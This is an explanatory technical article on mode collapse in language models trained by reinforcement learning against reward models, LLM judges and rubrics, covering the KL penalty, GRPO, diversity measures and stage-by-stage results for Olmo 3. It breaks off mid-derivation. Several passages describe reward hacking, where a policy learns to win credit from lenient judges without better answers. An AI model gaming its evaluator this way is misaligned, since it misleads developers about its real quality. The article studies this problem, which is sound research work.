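# Mode collapse when language models are trained by reinforcement learning against learned evaluators of text

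## How a language model is trained against a learned judge of its text

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text, given the text so far. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, then train it further to make its answers more useful or safer. No program can check whether a piece of advice or a short story is right, so for much of this second stage developers use another learned model, an evaluator, to score answers. They then adjust the first model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the scores come from human comparisons, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when they come from another language model.

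Training of this kind tends to narrow what the model writes. A model that once answered the same request with many different stories may come to give nearly the same story every time. Researchers call this mode collapse. The remaining answers may be the best ones, but they may also be conventional, or worthless text that the evaluator wrongly scores highly, and researchers cannot tell which from the score alone. On moral questions, a model might keep its variety and exploit no weakness in its evaluator, yet still give answers that nobody could justify morally.

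### One training step

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. Here the policy, written $\pi_\theta$, is a probability distribution over answers $y$ to a prompt $x$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights. The model produces an answer one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. It draws each token at random according to its probability, so two answers to the same prompt usually differ. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

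Before reinforcement learning, developers usually put the raw model through supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to reproduce example answers, often written by people for this purpose, by raising the probability of each successive token. The fine-tuned model is the usual starting point for the policy. A frozen copy of it serves as the reference model, against which developers measure how far the policy has moved.

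Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a typical set-up in *Rubrics as Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, about 20,000 science prompts. For each prompt, the policy sampled 16 answers. A different model, GPT-4o-mini, scored each answer between 0 and 1. The training algorithm then compared each score with the average of the 16 and changed the weights so that the tokens of above-average answers became more probable and those of below-average answers less so. The cycle then repeated with new prompts and the updated policy.

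The policy in this loop learns only from its own samples, so answers it produces often have many chances to be rewarded, and even a good answer cannot be rewarded if the policy never produces it.

The setup has changed little since, though the models are newer. *MatrixReward* (2026) trains Qwen3-8B as the policy, sampling eight answers per prompt. The larger Qwen3.6-35B-A3B evaluates the answers, and a third model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, writes the grading criteria.

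### Three kinds of evaluator

The reward model is the oldest of the three devices in common use. The standard recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's account of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt from best to worst. Ranking four answers yields six pairs, and ranking nine yields 36. The researchers then removed a language model's final layer, which outputs token probabilities, and trained the rest to output a single number $r(x, y)$ for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$.

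People supply only comparisons, so something has to connect comparisons to numbers. The usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the two scores. A gap of one point corresponds to a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of two points to 88%. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt would not change the probabilities, so a score of 3.2 means little until it is compared with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

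Developers who use an LLM judge don't need to fit a reward model. They give an existing language model the prompt, the answer and an instruction to grade the answer, commonly from 1 to 10, then rescale the grade to between 0 and 1. Using a strong model as a grader became popular with *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which was about evaluating chatbots. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) reported that training directly on such grades worked better than first training a reward model on the judge's preferences. One likely reason, given in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), is that a reward model learns from answers the early policy wrote, and the policy's answers look less and less like those as it improves. Some developers also put a reference answer in the judge's prompt, as in *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026), which used Qwen3-14B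 as the judge.

The third device splits the grade into parts. A rubric is a list of written criteria with weights, usually specific to one prompt, and an LLM judge decides for each criterion whether the answer meets it. Gunjal and colleagues write the reward as

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$ and $c_j$ is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not. They had language models write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt and used weights of 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. Take a rubric with one criterion of each type, so that the weights add up to 2.9. An answer that meets everything except the important criterion scores 2.2 / 2.9, or 0.76. An answer that fails the *essential* criterion and meets the other three still scores 0.66.

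Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall grade, which worked better than the fixed sum. Compared with training on a plain 1–10 grade, it raised scores by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a test of clinical conversations, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The GPQA-Diamond figure is more reliable because those questions have an answer key, whereas GPT-4o-mini graded the HealthBench answers and had also supplied the rewards in training.

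All three devices approximate what the developers want, which nobody can measure directly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this unknown target the ground-truth reward and distinguishes it from the proxy reward, the score used in training. A reward model is a proxy because it generalises from a finite set of comparisons by people who disagree; OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. An LLM judge has the biases of the model it is built on, such as a bias towards long answers. A rubric can omit important criteria, and the judge can misapply those it includes.

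In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared several judges, criterion by criterion, with the majority verdict of three stronger models. On medical prompts, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the majority 92% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 83%, and Qwen3-30B-A3B only 62%. Nearly all of Qwen3-30B-A3B's errors were lenient. In 37% of all its verdicts it passed a criterion that the panel rejected, and in 1% it failed one that the panel accepted. The panel is also a proxy, and Mahmoud and colleagues treat it only as a stronger reference. But a cheap, lenient judge is a realistic choice for training, and the policy will receive reward for whatever the judge wrongly passes.

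### The objective

Most of this training aims to maximise one quantity:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

$D$ is the collection of training prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. The inner average runs over the answers that the policy gives to a prompt, each counted as often as the policy gives it, and $r(x,y)$ is the evaluator's score. The second term is the KL penalty. It contains the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a coefficient $\beta \geq 0$ that developers choose, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

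$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the policy puts probability on answers that the reference model would seldom give.

Suppose the reference model gives each of ten answers with a probability of 10%, and after training the policy gives the same one every time. The divergence is then the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the policy loses 0.23 points of reward. The penalty does not rule out collapse, because the collapsed policy still beats the untrained one if its single answer scores more than 0.23 points above the average of the ten.

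Developers added the penalty to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and to preserve variety and prevent collapse onto single high-reward answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives both reasons. The first has held up reasonably well, but *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* disputes the second. It shows that under common settings, such as a small $\beta$, the distribution that maximises the penalised objective is itself concentrated.

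Rafailov and colleagues' method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model or sampling loop. They proved that, under the Bradley–Terry model, the policy that solves this simpler problem also maximises the KL-penalised objective.

### PPO and GRPO

For several years, the standard algorithm for optimising this objective was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO gives each token an *advantage*, which measures how much better the outcome was than expected, and raises the token's probability if the advantage is positive or lowers it if negative. The expectation comes from a second network, the value model, which is typically about as large as the policy. To keep a single update from going too far, PPO uses clipping, which removes any incentive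 to push the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one outside a narrow band around 1. Many small updates in the same direction can still move the policy a long way, so the KL penalty is used to limit the total distance.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), keeps the clipping and drops the value model. Its estimate of what to expect is simply the average score of the other answers in the group and the answer itself. For a group of $G$ answers with scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

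$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

and every token in the answer receives that same advantage. Suppose a judge gives four answers the grades 9, 6, 5 and 4. The mean is 6, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{(9+0+1+4)/4} \approx 1.87$.

| Answer | Grade | Grade minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | +3 | +1.60 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 5 | −1 | −0.53 |
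| D | 4 | −2 | −1.07 |

The update makes A more probable and C and D less probable. It does not act on B directly, though B's probability can still shift as the others change. The judge only has to score A above the other three for A to become more probable, even if A is not a good answer.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives grades of 7.3, 7.0, 6.9 and 6.8 exactly the same advantages as the grades in the table, so a small gap that may be only noise in the judge changes the policy as much as a large one. If all four grades are equal, the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. Separation between scores matters for policy-gradient training in general. Razin and colleagues proved that even an evaluator that ranks every pair of answers correctly can make progress extremely slow if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers that the policy is likely to produce.

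GRPO's objective includes a KL penalty, but its use varies. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question and a KL coefficient of $\beta = 0.04$. It also describes an iterative variant that periodically replaces the reference model with the current policy, so the penalty measures only the distance from the latest reference model. Some later work omits the penalty, as *AgentMath* (2025) does to encourage exploration.

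### What mode collapse means

The term "mode collapse" comes from research on image generation. A generative adversarial network (GAN) has a generator, which turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell those images from real ones. The paper that introduced the method, *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), uses the name "the Helvetica scenario" for a failure in which the generator maps too many random inputs to the same output. The later name refers to the modes, or peaks, of a distribution. Real images fall into many clusters, and a collapsed generator covers only some of them. Ian Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) says that complete collapse is rare but partial collapse is common, as when a set of generated pictures all show the same dog from different angles.

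In a language model, mode collapse means that the policy concentrates on a small part of the answers that would be acceptable or would score well. The collapse is usually partial. For example, a hundred stories about a wise frog may differ in every sentence but share one plot. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) uses the term "outcome-level" for this sort of collapse, where many end results would earn comparable reward but the policy reaches only a few of them.

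The term "mode collapse" is borrowed from work on GANs, where it means a departure from a target, the distribution of real images. Training against an evaluator provides no such target, so someone has to decide which answers are acceptable before anyone can say that some are missing. The sum of two numbers has one acceptable answer, and a policy that always gives it has not collapsed in any useful sense. A request for career advice has many acceptable answers, and people disagree about how many a moral question has.

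Reward hacking means raising the evaluator's score without improving what the score was meant to measure. It often accompanies mode collapse and is easily confused with it, but either can occur alone. A policy that gives the same excellent story every time has collapsed without hacking the reward. A policy may also learn several ways to get undeserved credit and use all of them, and a measure of variety would not detect this.

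Training is also meant to narrow the model's answers to some extent. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception held by half of all people, which a model should know about but should not assert in half of its answers. Removing the answers that assert it lowers the policy's entropy (the spread of its probability) without losing anything useful. A fall in entropy is therefore weak evidence of mode collapse until someone checks which answers disappeared.

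"Model collapse" has a different cause from mode collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for what happens when each generation of models learns from text that the previous generation wrote. Rare content disappears first, because a finite sample tends to miss it and the next model never learns it. In the paper's experiment with a small language model, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, rose from 20 to 28 over successive generations when the researchers kept none of the original data, but the damage was minor when they kept a tenth of it. That process involves no evaluator, whereas mode collapse under reinforcement learning comes from the pressure of the evaluator's score. It can happen to one model in a single training run, and fresh human text among the prompts would not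 remove that pressure.

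## How narrowing is measured and at which stage of training it appears

Researchers sample many answers to one prompt and compare them with each other to find out which answers a model has stopped giving. They can compare the answers by wording, meaning or logical relation, and these methods often give different results.

### Four measures of variety

Suppose a user has broken a friend's vase and asks whether to admit it. Four samples from one model read "Tell her the truth today", "Be honest with your friend now", "Say what happened, without delay" and "Confess at once". Four samples from a second model read "Tell her the truth today", "Tell her the truth now", "Never tell her the truth" and "Keep the truth from her". The first model gives the same advice in four different wordings, while the second gives two opposite pieces of advice, twice each, in mostly the same words.

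Distinct n-grams measure wording. An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words or tokens, and the simplest score divides the number of different n-grams by the total number. Longer texts repeat more words by chance, so recent studies use an expectation-adjusted version (EAD). It divides the number of different n-grams, $U$, by the number one would expect from $T$ random draws out of a vocabulary of size $V$:

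$$\mathrm{EAD} = \frac{U}{V\left[1 - \left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{T}\right]}$$

To compare meanings, researchers use an embedding model, which turns each answer into a vector (a list of numbers) so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For $K$ answers with vectors $e_1, \dots, e_K$, the mean embedding distance is

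$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i, e_j)$$

The Vendi score uses the same cosines. Arrange them in a $K \times K$ table, divide every entry by $K$, and compute the table's eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which add up to 1 and show how the answers spread over independent directions. The score is

$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

It equals 1 when all the answers are identical and $K$ when they are all unrelated, so it can be read as the effective number of different answers.

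Contradiction scores come from a classifier that estimates whether one text entails or contradicts another. For each pair of answers, researchers subtract the probability of contradiction from the probability of entailment. The score is 1 minus the average of these differences. A score of 0 means that the answers all entail one another, a score of 1 means that they are neutral on balance, and a score above 1 means that contradictions outweigh entailments.

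| Measure | One piece of advice, four wordings | Two opposite pieces of advice |
|---|---|---|
| Different words / all words | 19/19 = 1.00 | 9/20 = 0.45 |
| Mean embedding distance | 0 | 0.67 |
| Vendi score | 1 | 2 |
| Contradiction score | 0 | 1.33 |

The word count ranks the two models in the wrong order if the advice is what matters. The other three rows are based on perfect tools, with a cosine of 1 for matching advice and 0 for opposite advice, and a classifier that is always certain and correct. Real embedding models may place "tell her" and "never tell her" close together because both are about the same subject. Contradiction scores are also ambiguous, because four unrelated answers get the same score of 1 as three answers that agree and one that contradicts them.

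Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, applied all four measures to Olmo 3, a family of open models. On requests for short stories, EAD rose from 0.23 in the raw model to 0.80 in one of the finished models, while the mean embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20 and the Vendi score from 6.9 to 2.6. Anyone who counted words alone would have concluded that training made the stories more varied. Some of the rise in EAD may only mean that the finished model no longer gets stuck repeating itself, as raw models often do.

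Scoring answers one at a time cannot detect collapse. If a judge gives "Confess at once" nine points out of ten, a model that gives this advice every time averages nine, and so does a model that alternates between four different nine-point answers. GPT-4.1-mini, acting as judge, preferred the finished Olmo 3 models' stories to the raw model's in 97% of comparisons, although the finished models had lost 63% of their variety, measured by embedding distance. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites a similar case from Pandey's study of AI agents, in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five rounds of evaluation while output diversity fell by a factor of 6.5.

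### The first reports and a mistaken diagnosis

The term "mode collapse" became popular for language models through *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post by janus, the pseudonym of a researcher then working at the AI safety company Conjecture. In one test, janus asked OpenAI's text-davinci-002 for a random integer between 0 and 100, and the model put much of its probability on 97. In the post's original title, janus blamed RLHF for the collapse.

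That diagnosis was wrong about this model. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus reported that OpenAI had used human feedback data to train text-davinci-002, but through supervised fine-tuning on highly rated samples rather than reinforcement learning. The observations still stood, but they were now evidence that supervised fine-tuning could cause mode collapse.

A later post from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, compared text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 (which OpenAI had trained with RLHF) and the raw model behind both. The concentration on 97 did not appear in text-davinci-003. On four prompts that asked for random numbers, the raw model did not consistently have the highest entropy. The post also suggested that RLHF might cause less collapse than ordinary fine-tuning because the KL penalty limits how far the policy's entropy can move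 from the starting model's, and ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such limit.

The post used only four prompts and measured only the entropy of the next token. A commenter objected that a model can have many ways to word each sentence and still reach the same outcome, citing a model whose stories kept ending in a wedding party after OpenAI trained it too hard against a learned score of positive sentiment. Such a model might look as varied as any other when measured token by token. The same commenter found that text-davinci-003 wrote only one sort of cheerful poem, while text-davinci-002 readily changed topic and form. The post's author had tried to compare whole answers with embeddings but gave up because the distances came out large even for similar texts.

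Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) ran a more controlled comparison in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA base model to summarise Reddit posts, using about 120,000 posts with summaries. They then trained a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons and trained the fine-tuned model against it using PPO with a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.05$. For each of 500 posts, they sampled 16 summaries from each version.

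The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike than the fine-tuned model's, both in wording and in embedding distance. The contradiction scores did not differ meaningfully, but good summaries of one post should not contradict each other anyway. Kirk and colleagues also pooled one summary from each of the 500 posts to see whether the model wrote in the same way whatever the input. RLHF lowered variety only slightly across these pooled summaries.

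The researchers also had the reward model pick the best of 16 summaries from the fine-tuned model, with no further training. Across posts, the chosen summaries were about as varied in wording and meaning as the fine-tuned model's ordinary output, or more so. Selection by the evaluator therefore does not by itself explain the drop in variety across posts, and something else in the reinforcement learning contributes to it. The researchers also raised the KL penalty, expecting more variety and lower quality, but both variety and quality fell.

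The result applies less widely than people often assume. In a second experiment, with models trained to follow general instructions, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful differences in variety. They suspected that the measures work poorly on long answers, and RLHF models tend to write longer ones.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

The developers of Olmo 3 published the model after each stage of training, which let Karouzos and colleagues see at which stages its outputs became less varied. They tested 13 versions, each with about seven billion weights, on 15 tasks ranging from school mathematics to contested social questions. Most tasks had 500 prompts, and each version answered each prompt 16 times. One version, Base, is the raw model, and the other 12 come from three separate lines of further training that start from Base.

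Training for the Think line began with fine-tuning on about 2.3 million answers with written-out reasoning from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. It continued with DPO on about 200,000 preference pairs and ended with reinforcement learning, using a variant of GRPO with no KL penalty. The Instruct line started from the fine-tuned Think model and continued with fine-tuning on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, followed by DPO and the same kind of reinforcement learning. The six RL-Zero models went straight from Base to reinforcement learning.

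The table gives the change in mean embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of Base's, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | (skipped) | (skipped) | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's loss of variety occurred while it learned to imitate two teachers, before it had received any reward. Instruct's first figure does not show that some variety had been recovered. Instruct started from a model that had already lost 62% of its variety, and training on broader data restored a median of 40% of what was lost. DPO then removed much of the recovered variety. The average Vendi score fell from about 3.4 in Base to about 1.8 in the finished Think and Instruct models, which means that 16 samples contained the equivalent of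 fewer than two distinct answers on average.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the different paths mainly to the training data, since both lines used the same three methods. That is plausible for the first stage, though Instruct also had a different starting point and dropped the written-out reasoning. When they made the Think models answer without reasoning first, accuracy fell by up to 32 percentage points on the harder tasks and variety did not generally return, so the narrowing was in the weights and not caused by writing out the reasoning before each answer.

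The loss of diversity was among the largest on PRISM, a set of conversations that the researchers used to test whether training imposes one view on contested topics. The finished Think and Instruct models both lost 78% of Base's embedding distance, and the Vendi score fell from 4.6 to 1.6. Think had lost about three quarters of the distance after supervised fine-tuning alone. Its contradiction score stayed just above 1, at 1.04, so its answers still contradicted one another at times, whereas Instruct's score fell to 0.95. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether Think's contradictions reflected a real range of positions or just inconsistency. GPT-4.1-mini chose the finished models over Base in more than 90% of comparisons on these prompts.

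### Removed errors and lost alternatives

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes, since wrong answers differ from one another more than right ones do. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Base got 56% of its first answers right and Think got 93%. To separate the removal of errors from narrowing among correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety on six tasks with checkable answers, once over all 16 samples and once over only the correct ones. If training had only removed errors, variety among the correct answers would have stayed the same.

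The share of the loss of diversity that remained among correct answers depended heavily on the task. It was 83% on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions about format, between 57% and 64% in mathematics, 38% on the programming problems in MBPP, and under 10% on those in HumanEval. But the programming figures come from a general-purpose embedding model. When the researchers compared the structure of the programs directly, Think's correct solutions were much more alike than Base's.

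Narrowing among correct answers reduces the benefit of majority voting, a common way to improve accuracy by sampling many answers and taking the most frequent one. With 16 samples, voting raised Base's accuracy on GSM8K by 24 percentage points but Think's by only 0.4, partly because Think was already accurate and partly because its answers were nearly identical. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, voting generally lowered accuracy because the most frequent answer was often the misconception.

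PRISM has no answer key, so the same split is impossible there. When a model stops giving an opinion on a contested question, it may have dropped an error or a defensible position, and the 78% figure includes both.

### How much of this to blame on evaluators

The Olmo 3 results are weak evidence about reinforcement learning with learned evaluators, because most of the rewards did not come from such an evaluator. Karouzos and colleagues describe the rewards for Think and Instruct as verifiable, meaning that a program can compare a mathematical answer with the known one, run code or check a required format. The same holds for the RL-Zero models trained on mathematics, code and instruction following. RL-Zero-General may be an exception, because general requests seldom have an answer that a program can check. It kept 91% of Base's embedding distance on PRISM.

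A learned evaluator did play a part in Instruct's DPO stage, because a GPT model judged some of the training pairs. Instruct lost 23% at that stage and Think lost 4%. This gap does not isolate the judge's effect, because Think had little left to lose and the two datasets also differed in other ways.

A narrow finished model is therefore poor evidence that its evaluator caused the narrowing. Testing that requires comparing the model before and after the stage that used the evaluator. Kirk and colleagues did this, but their result was clear only for summarisation. The 93% that RL-Zero kept does not show that learned evaluators are harmless either, because its rewards were mostly programmatic. The RL-Zero models also learned less. They solved 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems, and the judge rated their stories about the same as Base's.

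Evaluators may also have had an indirect effect that neither study measured. GPT-4, one of Instruct's sources, had already gone through RLHF. A model trained to copy GPT-4 could inherit whatever narrowing GPT-4's evaluator caused, and that narrowing would appear under supervised fine-tuning in a table like the one above.

### Describing a distribution without sampling from it

Narrowing also appears in models other than Olmo 3. According to Karouzos and colleagues' summary, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found highly similar outputs from models across many families and sizes. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) revisited janus's random numbers with newer models. When asked for a uniformly random integer from 1 to 100, GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of 200 calls. When told not to pick 42, it picked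 37 in 52% of calls. Five other model families also favoured particular numbers: 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1.

The researchers then asked GPT-4o to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%, and it answered A every time. When they swapped the two probabilities, it answered B every time. Raising the temperature, which makes the token probabilities more even before sampling, could not fix this. On some prompts, the gap between the top two options was so wide that a 70/30 split would have needed a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

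Yet the same model could describe the distribution accurately when asked for all the probabilities at once. Jang and colleagues measured the error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities and runs from 0 to 1. The descriptions had an average error of 0.03, while the best of eight prompts that asked for one sample at a time had an error of 0.43.

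The gap also appears on questions of opinion. The researchers gave GPT-4o descriptions of imaginary Americans and had it answer survey questions as each of them. For 57% of person-question pairs, it gave the same answer in all 50 calls. Pooled over 100 such people, its answers differed from the real survey results by 0.46 on average, compared with 0.22 when the model estimated the results directly in one call. A collapsed model may therefore still be able to report how people disagree. A user who asks a contested question once would usually learn more from such a report than from one randomly drawn answer, but the user has to ask for it, or developers have to train the model to offer it.

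Jang and colleagues also measured the sampling error at each stage of OLMo-2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. The error rose at every stage, from 0.24 in the raw model to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, with the smallest increase at the last stage. It also rose from 0.20 to 0.45 in Mistral-7B, whose developers describe supervised fine-tuning without RLHF, and from 0.19 to 0.34 in Llama-3.1-8B, whose developers did use RLHF. Sampling can therefore get much worse without RLHF, but these are small models that differ in many other respects, so the comparison does not show that RLHF causes less of the error.

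### Models that are too varied

All these results describe a loss relative to an earlier version of the model or to a distribution that the researchers chose. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compared models with people instead, and found errors in both directions. Their measure is the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt coincide. For a distribution $p$ over possible answers, it is

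$$C(p) = \sum_a p(a)^2$$

One measure of narrowing is the model's collision probability, the chance that two independently sampled answers are the same, divided by that of the human answers. If people split evenly between two options, their collision probability is 0.5. A model that picks one option 90% of the time has a collision probability of 0.82, so the ratio is 1.64. A ratio above 1 means the model is too narrow, and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied.

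On three large social surveys, three of the four instruction-tuned models were too narrow, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started close to 1. On programming problems, where structural similarity between two programs replaced exact matches, the two Gemma models were too narrow and both Qwen models were too varied. The four medians ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. The human programs were all accepted solutions, but the models' programs only had to be valid Python, so some of the Qwen models' extra variety may have come from bugs.

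Skobelev and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on human answers. A small amount of data could make matters worse: Qwen3.5-2B's ratio on one survey rose to 2.22 before it recovered. Beyond about 3,000 examples, the median ratio came within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey. On the programming problems, the ratios also moved towards 1 from both sides. The researchers proved that this has to happen if the fit becomes good enough, because for a human distribution $p$ and a model $q$,

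$$|C(q) - C(p)| \leq \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

Supervised fine-tuning therefore moves the variety of a model's output towards that of the fine-tuning data, and does not inherently narrow it. For Olmo 3's Think line, that data was the output of two other models, while here it was the answers of thousands of people.

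## Why maximising a score concentrates probability on few answers

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to match its data, and a model that fits well enough produces outputs about as varied as the data. Reinforcement learning against an evaluator also has a target, but it is implicit. It is the one policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective, and it is determined by the reference model, the scores and the coefficient $\beta$. At commonly used settings, that policy often puts nearly all its probability on a few answers.

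### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Now multiply each answer's reference probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and divide by the total, $Z$, so that the results add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

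Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives $r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$. Put this into $J$, and the reference probabilities cancel:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy for any $\beta > 0$. The result is well known, and direct preference optimisation relies on it. Dymetman (2026) gives this proof in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* and adds that it also covers a model that cannot represent $\pi^*$. The policy with the highest $J$ that such a model can represent is the one with the smallest divergence from $\pi^*$.

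$Z$ drops out when one answer's probability is divided by another's:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

The odds between two answers therefore depend only on their odds in the reference model and on the difference between their scores divided by $\beta$.

### Small gaps, ties and the choice of β

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues worked out what this formula implies for variety in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. When the reference model gives two answers equal probability, the ratio of their probabilities under the best policy grows exponentially with the difference in their scores. If the scores differ by 0.1 and $\beta = 0.001$, which the paper describes as a commonly used value, the best policy favours the higher-scoring answer by a factor of $e^{100}$,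 or about $2.7 \times 10^{43}$.

Learned evaluators routinely produce gaps of this size. In the four-criterion rubric described earlier, an answer that misses only the optional criterion scores about 0.9 instead of 1. With $\beta = 0.01$, that gap of 0.1 divides the answer's probability relative to a perfect one by about 22,000. Reward models have wider scales. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a one-point gap means people choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. With $\beta = 1$ and equal reference probabilities, the best policy would produce the two answers in the same proportion. With $\beta = 0.05$, the odds become $e^{20}$, or about 485 million to one, even though people prefer the other answer 27% of the time. Only the quotient $r/\beta$ matters, so halving $\beta$ has the same effect as doubling every score.

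In GRPO, the coefficient $\beta$ does not alone set the strength of the penalty, because GRPO divides the scores by their standard deviation $\sigma$ within the group but does not divide the penalty. Apart from a common factor, the update is the same as with undivided scores and a coefficient of $\beta\sigma$, so the penalty is weakest on prompts where the judge's grades differ least. If the grades for one prompt have a standard deviation of 0.05, the $\beta = 0.04$ used in *DeepSeekMath* acts like 0.002, and a gap of 0.1 between two answers' grades pushes their odds towards $e^{50}$ instead of $e^{2.5}$.

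When two answers have the same score, the second term of the formula is zero and the best policy keeps the reference model's odds between them. If one good answer was a tenth as likely as another with the same score, it stays a tenth as likely for any choice of $\beta$. Training can still remove bad answers when the good ones tie.

If both the scores and the reference probabilities differ, $\beta$ decides how much extra score makes up for a lower starting probability. The two answers end up equally likely when

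$$r(y_2) - r(y_1) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)\big)$$

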